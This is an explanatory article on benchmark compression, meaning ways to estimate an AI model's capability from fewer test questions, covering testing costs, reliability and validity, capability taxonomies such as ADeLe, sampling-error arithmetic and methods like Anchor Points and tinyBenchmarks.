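# Measuring quickly how capable an advanced AI system is

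## What is being measured, and why does speed matter?

AI developers test each new model to find out what it can do, and outside groups and customers test it again after release. Full testing can take days and cost thousands of dollars, and new models keep arriving in the meantime. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to closely estimate the full result from a fraction of the testing, an approach they usually call benchmark compression. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject, which has grown rapidly since 2024.

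The aim is to measure capability, meaning what a system can do when properly set up and prompted. This can easily differ from what the system usually does. For example, a model that can solve a hard problem given an hour of computing may well give a wrong answer to a customer whose settings allow it ten seconds.

Suppose a developer wants to test a new model on 1,000 questions. Each question is an item, and the questions together with the rule for marking them make up a benchmark. The harness is the software that passes the questions to the model, supplies any tools it may use and records its answers. Whoever runs the test also decides how to word the prompts, how much computing the model may use on each question, and whether to give it extra training beforehand. These choices are called elicitation, and they are meant to bring out the model's best performance.

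Poor choices in test design can hide ability. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) gave the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through a machine. A conventional intelligence test would have severely underestimated his intelligence.

Suppose the new model gets 700 questions right. Reliability is how little that number would change if the developer repeated the measurement. It would change somewhat because models normally pick their words partly at random. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) puts the usual shift between runs at 1 to 3 percentage points, and the shift between harnesses at more than 5. So a second run might give 720 correct answers, and another laboratory using its own harness might get 640 from the same model.

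Validity is how far a result reflects the ability it is said to measure. If all 1,000 questions and their answers were in the model's training data, it might score 99% every time anyone ran the test. That result would be reliable but almost useless as a measure of reasoning. Validity matters particularly for quick methods because a short test that perfectly reproduces the full test's score also reproduces the full test's flaws. Ling and colleagues therefore distinguish compression from benchmark repair, in which researchers remove bad questions and accept that the scores will change.

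### Scores, rankings and thresholds

Before shortening the test, the developer has to decide what kind of result they need. They may need an estimate of the model's score on the full benchmark, such as 70%. They may need a ranking, such as whether this version is better than last month's. Or they may need to know whether the model scores above a threshold, such as the 80% at which company policy calls for extra safeguards.

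A method can be good at one of these and bad at another. If 100 hand-picked questions happen to be easy and every model scores five points too high, the ranking is unaffected but every score is wrong. A short test may also estimate every score to within a point and still put two models in the wrong order when only half a point separates them. Ling and colleagues therefore want scores checked by the size of the error, rankings by reversals between close models, and thresholds by the rate of wrong decisions.

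The threshold question can take far less testing to answer than the others, but only when the model's score is far from the threshold. If a model gets 15 of its first 50 randomly chosen questions right, it is not going to reach 80%, and the developer can stop testing. A model whose true score is 79% may need almost the whole test, and even then the result may be unclear because of chance in which questions were chosen. "Undecided" is a proper result in that case, and a procedure that never returns it makes some results look more certain than they are.

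### What full testing costs

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who work at Microsoft Research, counted 40 language benchmarks in the release report for the model Qwen3.5 and 43 in the report for Kimi K2.5. Those published scores are a small part of the total, because developers run the same benchmarks repeatedly during training to compare versions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that the evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

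In an older example, running one model of 176 billion parameters through HELM, a large collection of language tests, took 4,200 GPU-hours, according to *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). A GPU is the kind of processor these models run on. The run would have taken 175 days on a single GPU, or 42 hours on a hundred GPUs sharing the work perfectly.

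The cost of running a test depends less on the number of questions than on how much the model writes to answer each one. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which collects evaluation results from many sources, assumes that a typical benchmark has 1,000 questions, each using about 100 tokens of input and 20 of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). That makes 120,000 tokens, or 192,000 if a second AI model marks the answers, and costs very little. A model that reasons at length before answering can use far more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives 16,000 to 64,000 output tokens as the typical allowance per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. At 16,000 tokens each, the same 1,000 questions could produce 16 million tokens of output instead of 20,000. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reported that, with the models of early 2025, the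 testing firm Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 evaluating 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 evaluating more than 80 others.

Costs rise again when the items are tasks for agents, models that work through many steps with tools. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites several hundred dollars for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and over $2,200 for the most expensive model on a related benchmark with images. A development cycle may include dozens of such passes. On OSWorld, where models operate a computer, one run can cost thousands of dollars. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) ran each model once, following the original benchmark, and suggests that the original used single runs to avoid that expense and because little variation was expected across more than 300 tasks. That expectation may be right, but a single run cannot confirm it. High cost therefore reduces reliability even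 when the benchmark has not been shortened.

*AutoformBench* (2026) gives the most detailed account of costs. In this benchmark, models translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Nine models made 3,069 attempts for $125,606, about $14,000 per model, and 61.8% of the money went on attempts that failed. Attempts at the 59 tasks that no model solved cost nearly $30,000. Those tasks are worth keeping because a stronger model could solve some of them, even though they don't help distinguish the nine models already tested.

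Careful elicitation can cost more than any of this. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that finding the upper limit of a system's capabilities requires measuring its best-case performance, with enough resources to get past incidental failures. Its examples are single projects that are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Having an agent produce an iPhone app cost about $1,000, and an experiment in which Anthropic had its models write a C compiler cost about $20,000.

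Different groups need quick answers for different reasons. Developers compare versions of a model during training, so an answer that comes after the next version is ready is of little use. Outside evaluators may have only a short time with a model before its release. Buyers want to know which of several models suits their own work, but published scores may not address that question at all. Governments need to know whether a model has reached a level at which some rule should apply, and Stanford HAI judges in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that the technology is advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating and governing it.

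### Several kinds of "rapid"

A "rapid" method may save calls to the model, money, human marking or waiting time. It may also have cost a good deal to build. Ling and colleagues write the total for a series of *K* models as

C(*K*) = C_build + C_refresh + (C_run,1 + … + C_run,*K*)

where C_build is the one-off cost of constructing the short test, C_refresh the cost of keeping it up to date, and C_run,*k* the cost of applying it to model *k*. They keep waiting time out of the sum, since hours and dollars do not add.

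Suppose the developer shortens the 1,000-question test to its 100 most informative questions, chosen by studying the full results of 50 earlier models (the reference models). Each new model then has 900 fewer questions to answer. But collecting the reference results took 50,000 answers, so the shorter test saves answers overall only from the 56th new model onward, or later if the questions need refreshing. If somebody else has already published those results, it saves the developer answers from the first new model.

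An adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far, might need only 50 questions instead of 1,000. But the developer has to run them one at a time. If each question takes a minute and the developer can run all 1,000 at once, the full test takes about a minute, while the adaptive test takes 50 minutes despite using 95% fewer calls.

If the answers are essays that people would otherwise mark, an AI judge can mark all 1,000 while people mark a sample of 100 to correct the judge's errors. People then mark 900 fewer essays, but the new model still has to write every essay, and the judge adds 1,000 model calls.

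Even without such a scheme, an experiment can cost little and still take hours. The one in *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) made 16,564 calls to eight models, which cost $5.35 in total and took about 9.3 hours.

### The anytime test

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), which predates today's language models, proposed an "anytime" intelligence test for any examinee, including people, apes, programs, and systems not yet built. The examiner could stop the test at any moment and use the score so far, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

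Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a new test because fairly simple programs can score well on ordinary IQ tests, even though those tests work well on people. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) also rejects famous single feats, such as those in chess and the quiz show Jeopardy!, as measures of machine intelligence. The new test places the examinee in a series of small artificial worlds, called environments. In each one, the examinee observes something, acts, and receives a reward between −1 and 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admitted only environments in which actions always affect the rewards and acting at random earns zero on average. They graded difficulty by the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, with an allowance for its running time. Unlike in ordinary adaptive testing, difficulty therefore does not depend on how earlier examinees did.

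The procedure begins with the lowest difficulty, ξ = 1, and a time slot τ of one microsecond. When the slot runs out, the examiner's software takes the average reward R in that environment and resets both numbers:

ξ ← ξ + ξR/2  τ ← τ + τ/2

An average reward of 0.5 at difficulty 8 raises the difficulty to 10, and an average reward of −0.5 lowers it to 6. The time slot grows by half either way. No environment is repeated, and the final score is the mean of the rewards from all of them. Tying the change in difficulty to the size of the reward prevents an examinee from exploiting the test. Under a cruder rule, it could do very well on easy environments, narrowly fail the next one to be sent back down, and keep collecting high rewards indefinitely. Here, the reward it loses to go back down offsets what it gains.

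After *k* environments, the time slots add up to 2(1.5^*k* − 1) microseconds, so a 20-minute test covers about 50 environments. A person who needs four seconds for each move would miss the first 38 and earn nothing in them. Even with a perfect performance in the remaining dozen, that person would score only about 0.24. A fast program could earn rewards in the early environments too. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe meant speed to count, and noted that it counts for less as the test goes on. They also allowed a longer starting slot for examinees of known speed, and offered a second version that counts moves instead of time. Someone who does badly on the timed version but well on the untimed one is slow but intelligent.

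A Spanish-funded project, documented on anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, put parts of this into practice from 2009 to 2011. In one trial, *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) applied the approach to Q-learning, a textbook algorithm that learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. The algorithm's rewards fell as theoretical difficulty rose, as they should.

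*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) put the test through a harder trial by comparing Q-learning with people. Twenty staff and doctoral students were given the same seven environments as the algorithm, each a small network of cells in which one moving figure left rewards and another left penalties. The people averaged 0.237 and the algorithm 0.259, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.506). Roughly as intended, both again earned lower rewards in more complex environments. But the researchers did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test was probably not general enough.

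The set-up partly explains this result. The team had tuned Q-learning over 400 combinations of settings for this sort of task, while the people had no preparation. The moving figures repeated fixed patterns and never reacted to the examinee, and what a person learned in one environment did not help in the next. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) acknowledged in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that the prototype also fixed difficulty and duration in advance. The comparison is therefore evidence against this choice of environments, but it did not test the claim that an adaptive version would quickly find the right level.

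The 2011 paper suggested the name "universal psychometrics" for the wider project of measuring mental abilities in any kind of system, living or artificial. According to the 2012 review, this is hard because practical tests tend to work by being designed for one population, and measurement becomes less accurate as the examinees become more diverse. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had hoped to escape this restriction, but most compression methods that rely on reference models still have it. These methods estimate how hard or informative a question is from the models that have already answered it, and they depend on the next model being similar enough to those.

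## What must an appraisal cover?

A short test can include only a small share of the possible questions, so its designer has to decide which abilities to cover. Some researchers start from a list of human mental abilities. Others rate each question by what it demands of whoever answers it. Developers and governments that worry about misuse start from the harm a model could do. A model can do well under one approach and still have a serious weakness, or a dangerous strength, that only another approach would reveal.

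### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide ability into ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100, adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists developed this theory over a century by giving people many different tests and studying which scores rise and fall together.

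| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain splits into narrower abilities, each with its own share of the points. General knowledge, for instance, gives two points each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of a fixed set of questions, which makes it hard for a model to score well by memorising answers. Anyone can check by hand whether a model can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time, but this is slow, and two careful assessors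 could reach different totals.

The zeros for memory storage are the most useful numbers in the table. Neither model could learn something in one session and keep it for later, and no benchmark of knowledge or mathematics would have shown that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out another advantage. Because psychologists fixed the structure beforehand, nobody can drop an awkward domain after seeing a model's results without openly revising the definition.

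The total is harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets nine points for its speed, as if speed could make up for missing memory. A model that could never retain anything new could score 90 out of 100. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traces the problem to using an ordinary average and proposes a measure of coherence instead. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, goes too far the other way, because it is zero whenever one score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, which would hide all the progress between them. It seems better to publish the ten scores and treat the total as a summary.

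The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already gets all 10 points for mathematics, so a successor that proved theorems no human could prove would score no higher. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition leaves open whether prompted performance is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the ten domains into 47 narrower abilities, and the shortest defensible version of their appraisal would test each ability at least once. It would need images and audio as well as text, because vision and hearing together account for 20 points. It also could not be very quick, because testing long-term memory requires a delay.

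### Rating what each question demands

Human categories may also be the wrong ones for machines. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider "reasoning" meaningful for machines but find "working memory" and "processing speed" not very informative. Psychologists can sort human abilities by how people differ because the human population is stable. AI models change every few months, and the same analysis would miss any ability that all current models have or all lack. Zhou and colleagues therefore choose abilities that are distinct in principle, meaning that many conceivable tasks need a lot of one and little of another.

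Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is volume, or how long a competent person would need. For example, ten easy sums marked as a single item are harder to get right than one easy sum. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.

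A written rubric defines levels from 0 to 5+ on each scale, with three example questions per level. The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. Zhou and colleagues did not calibrate the levels on real people, and one of their examples suggests that they need to. They say the Sally–Anne test may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the examinee has to say where Sally will look. Most children can answer correctly by about age five.

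The researchers then had GPT-4o use the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating everything by hand would have taken roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours. To check GPT-4o, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

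A new model then answers the questions. To find its ability on one scale, such as natural science, the evaluator keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the natural-science demand. Otherwise the model might fail a chemistry question because of the algebra in it. The evaluator calculates the success rate at each level and fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of about 3,800 questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower the percentage to below 40, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

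Repeating this for all 18 scales gives an ability profile. Unlike most benchmark compression, this needs no reference models.

The profile can also help explain results that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, though both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative ability was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question demands about level 2, while the hard olympiad questions demand 4 or even 5 on some scales. The model also did slightly worse on the science benchmark GPQA than on the easier part of OlymMATH, because GPQA requires much more scientific knowledge, though less reasoning.

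These ratings cast doubt on whether a benchmark's name shows what it covers. Zhou and colleagues expected a benchmark to place a wide range of demands on the abilities it claims to test and low demands on all others. None of their 20 benchmarks met both conditions. The questions in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied mainly in how much attention it takes to find the right details in a patient's notes, so running it does not cover medicine in an appraisal.

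### How well the profiles predict

ADeLe predicts an AI model's performance by training a small statistical model on that AI model's successes and failures. The statistical model takes the 18 ratings of each question and the guessability figure, and outputs the probability that the AI model will answer correctly. Training takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. An appraiser can then estimate results on new questions by having a language model rate them, without running the AI model.

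Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article on the method, puts its accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The matching number in the paper, 0.882 for GPT-4o, is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a random question GPT-4o got right than to a random one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. This differs from the share of correct predictions, which would be a less informative measure here. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so a predictor that always said "correct" would be right 71% of the time without identifying any question the model would get wrong.

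The 0.882 also applies to new questions from familiar tasks. For GPT-4o, the score fell to 0.852 on tasks left out of the training data and to 0.826 on whole benchmarks left out. Across all 15 models tested, the averages for these three conditions were 0.84, 0.81 and 0.75. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69, so ADeLe did better only on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. Scores fell most for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score fell from 0.853 to 0.710 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues partly blame a shortage of very hard questions, and that shortage would be worse for models stronger than o1.

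ADeLe does not seem to have a full second version yet. The ADeLe Team wrote in 2026 that models had advanced a great deal since version 1.0, and asked other researchers to help define newer versions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used version 1.0 in work on propensities, or what a model tends to do. The 2025 preprint does outline an extension, in which questions now rated 5+ would get a second rating on a scale from 5 to 10+, so that old results stay valid.

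It is less clear how many scales are necessary. The preprint reports that six of them predict almost as well as the full set, while the final paper maintains that no subset or rival list comes close to the full set. The ADeLe Team has since written that the initial choice of list matters little, as long as someone checks how well it predicts. Six scales may be enough to forecast scores on these 20 benchmarks, but they would not reveal a weakness on the other twelve scales. The shortest defensible appraisal therefore probably covers all 18 scales, with questions just above and below the level where the model starts to fail. Zhou and colleagues have built a smaller battery, ADeLe-Light, mostly by removing questions with redundant ratings, and it gives nearly the same profiles. However, some scales have few questions to spare. Only about 300 in the full battery were usable for measuring the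 understanding of other minds.

### Starting from the harm

Governments worry most about whether a model could help someone do serious damage, which neither of these lists was designed to measure. Developers' safety policies and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute concentrate on a few areas. One concern is that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and another is that it could find and exploit flaws in software. Evaluators also test how well a model works on its own, often by the length of task it can complete, because a model that needs no supervision can do more harm with any other skill. They test AI research too, because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of its successors.

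A general test can easily miss such abilities. Suppose a science benchmark has 1,000 questions, three of which concern growing viruses in a laboratory. If a model goes from getting none of those three right to getting all of them right, its score rises by 0.3 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

Efforts to make general tests reliable can make them even less informative about dangerous capabilities. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that needed long answers or had several valid ones, because an AI judge could not mark them reliably. They also dropped a few questions that GPT-4o did not rate, including some blocked by OpenAI's moderation filters. These choices are sensible for a general battery, but an attack on a computer network takes many steps and can succeed in many ways, and the filters are meant to catch dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately excluded specialised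 professional knowledge.

Tests of dangerous abilities cover only the harms that somebody thought of. Zhou and colleagues also complain that safety evaluators talk about levels of capability without defining a scale. A score of 40% on a set of hacking tasks depends on how hard the tasks are, and the same system may score differently on another set.

An appraisal needs at least one demanding test in every area where the appraiser is unwilling to miss a dangerous ability. Good results in one area cannot make up for skipping another. But some tests can be brief. If a model with good tools and plenty of attempts cannot find a known flaw in a small program, there is little need to spend a week testing whether it can break into a bank's computer systems. How developers use the results to decide whether to release a model is a separate question, with its own thresholds.

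### Letting a model write the list

Under any approach, someone has to identify the specific skills to test, and a single subject may contain hundreds. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes ACE, a system in which a language model splits a subject into areas and then into capabilities, writes problems with solutions for each capability, and checks the solutions. For mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini produced 78 capabilities in ten areas and 8,529 problems, or about 109 per capability.

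ACE also tries to avoid testing all 78 capabilities. It turns the description of each capability into a point on a map, so that similar capabilities lie close together. It tests two at random and estimates the rest from their neighbours. It then tests the capability whose estimate is least certain, and repeats the process.

This could save a lot of testing, but it assumes that a model has similar scores on similar skills. A search for hidden weaknesses needs to find sudden gaps between similar skills, and ACE could miss one by estimating a score instead of testing the skill. The list also contains only skills that o4-mini generated. That may be acceptable for mathematics, where textbooks already divide the subject into topics, but for new kinds of cyberattack, a human expert should at least check for missing skills.

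### What an average hides

Suppose a developer tests two models in five areas, with these results in per cent:

| Area | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 70 | 85 |
| Mathematics | 70 | 80 |
| Writing | 70 | 75 |
| Remembering earlier sessions | 70 | 15 |
| Finding software flaws | 70 | 95 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

A firm that wants an assistant to keep track of its clients should avoid model B, and a government worried about cyberattacks should examine it first, but the average gives neither a reason to treat the two models differently. Adding more areas makes this worse. If finding software flaws were one of 20 areas, a jump there from 40% to 95% would raise the average by only 2.75 points, and a single benchmark score can shift by at least that much between two runs of the same model.

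Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, examined how far such averages mislead in practice. They studied 27 models on 51 datasets. These were not language models but models that make predictions from tables of data. Nine of the 27 were the clear best choice on at least one dataset. The researchers also added imaginary models to the leaderboard. One that came sixth on every dataset finished first overall by average rank. Another came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the others, and it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures. The figure of nine in 27 may not hold for language models, but averaging their results also rewards a model for never doing badly, whereas an appraisal of dangerous abilities needs to measure what the model does best.

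In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and found that they have different strengths. A user who always knew which model to choose for each question would make 54% fewer errors, on average, than the best single model on each benchmark. With repeated attempts and a perfect judge to pick out the right answer, the user would make 82% fewer.

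Both numbers are upper limits, because they assume a perfect way of choosing, which nobody has. The 54% is also an average of very different results. Errors fell by 86% on one coding benchmark where the best model already scored 95%, but by only 14% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where it scored 41%. Average accuracy over the 16 benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, which cuts the total number of errors by about 36% if every benchmark counts equally. Even so, an appraiser who tests models one at a time may underestimate what a person with access to several can do, especially in work like programming, where answers are often easy to check.

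However, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 22 models on 820 problems and found that each model's ability was much the same in most categories. They attribute this to their problems, which were written to require several kinds of reasoning at once. Such a test ranks models well overall but is poor at finding a single missing skill.

### The conditions of a result

Patel and colleagues also ran the same models with different thinking budgets, which limit how much a model may reason before it answers. For several families, the gap between the lowest and highest setting was at least as large as the gap between neighbouring families. Gemma 4 31B gained about one unit of ability when its thinking was switched on, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 73% chance of answering a typical question correctly. So a capability score is incomplete unless it states the thinking budget.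 ADeLe's profile of o1, for example, describes the model at its "low" reasoning setting.

Tools matter for a similar reason. A long multiplication problem tests a model's arithmetic if the model has no calculator, but with one it tests little more than whether the model can enter the numbers. The people using the model can matter too. In a small pilot by Patel and colleagues, the 15 best participants working with AI scored above every model working alone, while the average participant with AI ranked near the middle.

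The report should state how many attempts the system was allowed, because this can greatly change the result. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. The 83% figure is relevant only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer can check by running the code, but a patient asking about a drug dose cannot check, so the 30% figure is the relevant one for the patient. The report should also say how it treats runs that crash or return nothing. In the raw averages of Patel and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower at its highest setting than at the next setting down, only because 2.3% of its runs at the highest setting had failed.

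Every score should also come with the cost per task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best single model in the study by Fowler and colleagues cost about $2.61 per task, and they calculate that an ideal choice among models could match its accuracy for about 25 cents. A complete result for that model would read something like "41% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using a command line, at the default thinking budget, averaged over ten attempts, for $2.61 per task".

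## How many test questions are enough?

A result such as "41% on Terminal-Bench 2.0" also needs a margin of error, which depends mainly on how many questions the model answered. In the simplest short test, the developer runs the model on a random sample of the benchmark's questions and reports the share it gets right. More elaborate methods are worth the trouble only if they work better than random sampling.

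### The error of a random sample

Suppose a model would get a share *p* of all questions of some kind right, and the developer gives it *n* of them at random. The score on the sample will miss *p* by an amount that varies from sample to sample. The standard error measures the typical size of the miss:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16. With 50 questions, the standard error is √(0.16/50), or 5.7 percentage points, so the margin is about 11 points either way. With 400 questions the margin is about 4 points, and with 1,000 it is about 2.5. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

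Fifty questions are enough to tell a model that scores 80% from one that scores 50%, but not from one that scores 78%. Each separate score also needs its own sample of questions, so measuring a model's score in each of ten areas to within 8 points takes about 100 questions per area, or 1,000 in total.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. If a model gets all 50 questions right, *p* = 1 and the formula gives a margin of zero. But a model that is right only 94% of the time would also get all 50 right about once in 22 tries, so a perfect score on 50 questions is weak evidence that the model is always right. The same arithmetic applies to tests of dangerous abilities, so a model that fails 50 hacking tasks in a row might still succeed at 6% of such tasks.

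The margin shrinks if the developer only wants to reproduce the score on one fixed benchmark of *N* questions. The standard error is then multiplied by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)). With 400 questions out of 1,000, the margin falls from 4 points to 3, and with all 1,000 it is zero. But the benchmark's makers could have written other questions, so even with all 1,000, any claim about the underlying ability still has a margin of 2.5 points. Studies of benchmark compression measure error against the full benchmark score, so their figures leave out the error that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

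### Comparing two models

Suppose a new version of a model is right 80% of the time and the old version 76%. If each answers its own random set of 400 questions, both scores are uncertain, and the gap between them has a margin of error of 5.7 points, so a real improvement of 4 points could easily go undetected.

It is better to give both versions the same 400 questions. The effect of an unusually easy set then mostly cancels out. Only the questions on which exactly one version is right affect the gap. If the new version alone is right on a share *b* of questions, and the old version alone on a share *c*, the standard error of the gap is

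√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*)

With *b* = 8% and *c* = 4%, the margin on the gap falls to 3.4 points. The table gives the margins, in percentage points, for other test lengths.

| Questions per model | One model's score | Gap, different questions | Gap, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| 400 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

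To reduce the margin of error on the gap to 4 points, the developer needs about 820 questions per model if the models answer different questions, and about 280 if they answer the same ones. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points requires roughly twice as many in either case.

The saving from testing two models on the same questions depends on how similar the models are. It would be zero if their successes were unrelated, but models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to similar designs, overlapping training data and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

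That similarity helps when comparing models, but it makes their average score less precise. Suppose a laboratory tests many models on the same 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. Each model is right 80% of the time, and the correlation between any two models' results is 0.5. Their average score then has a margin of error of about 7.6 points. Testing more models barely reduces it, because they all answer the same questions, which may be easier or harder than the benchmark as a whole.

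How much evaluators can shorten a test therefore depends on the size of the gap they need to detect. For some widely used benchmarks, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, fewer than 20% of the questions have given results close to those of the full set. But in their survey, Ling and colleagues found no compression ratio that is safe for every benchmark.

### Questions that overlap

All these margins assume that each question supplies fresh evidence. Consider a reading test with 1,000 questions, ten on each of 100 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong together. If the correlation between answers on the same passage is *r*, and each passage has *m* questions, then *n* questions are worth only

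*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.3, the 1,000 questions are worth about 270, and the margin for an 80% model is 4.8 points instead of 2.5.

If the test is shortened to 100 questions, taking one from each of the 100 passages gives 100 independent questions and a margin of error of 8 points. Taking all ten questions from each of ten passages widens the margin to about 15 points, because those 100 questions are worth only 27 independent ones.

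Even very weak overlap between questions matters in a large benchmark. If every pair of questions had a correlation of just 0.001 beyond what the model's general ability explains, 1,000 questions would be worth about 500 independent ones, and no number of questions could be worth more than 1,000 independent ones. Overlap is also hard to see by reading the questions. In their survey, Ling and colleagues warn that questions with quite different wording may still test similar abilities.

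### Short tests built from earlier results

Overlap between questions is a nuisance when measuring an ability, but it also lets developers shorten the test. If any given model almost always gets the same result on a group of 40 questions, a developer can ask one and infer the results of the other 39. Developers usually find such groups by looking at the full results of reference models.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, divide the work into two stages. The developer first chooses which questions to keep, then finds a rule that estimates a new model's full score from its answers to those questions.

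Anchor Points, a method from 2024, uses clustering to choose a small set of test questions. It represents each question as a list of the reference models' results on it, such as right, wrong, wrong, right. It groups questions with similar lists and keeps the most central question in each group. The estimated score is the average result on the kept questions, weighted by group size. If one question represents 40 out of 1,000, a right answer adds 4 percentage points to the estimate.

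tinyBenchmarks, also from 2024, first fits a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each AI model an ability (item response theory). It clusters the questions by these fitted values. After a new model has answered the kept questions, tinyBenchmarks estimates the model's ability and uses it to predict the result on every question it skipped. The version known as GP-IRT blends this prediction with an Anchor Points average.

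metabench draws on several benchmarks at once. It divides the range of ability into bands, keeps the question that is most informative within each band, and fits a curve from the answers to the full score. Bowyer and colleagues note that it needs many reference models to work well. Gilles Gignac and David Ilić took a similar psychometric approach in 2025 to derive 60-question benchmarks, which are short enough to make comparisons with people feasible. Sixty random questions would have a margin of about 10 points for an 80% model, so a test of that length relies heavily on good selection.

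### An experiment with 11 methods

Zhang and colleagues tested how well such methods work, using 19 benchmarks with full results for at least 84 models each. They compared five existing methods (the plain average of a random sample, two versions of Anchor Points and two of tinyBenchmarks) with six that nobody had applied to this problem before. One of the six simply takes a random sample and uses the reference models' results to fit a regression that predicts the full score from answers on the sample.

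In the first experiment, a random three-quarters of the models served as reference models, and each method was used to estimate the scores of the rest from 50 answers per model. The researchers repeated this 100 times. The plain random average missed the full score by 4.8 points on average, about what the sampling formula predicts. Adding the regression reduced the error to 2.9 points, an average reduction of 37% across the benchmarks. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the one that worked best on the reference models raised the reduction only to 42%. GP-IRT, which uses carefully chosen questions, reduced the error by 30%. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning how to convert the answers into a score rather than from choosing the questions.

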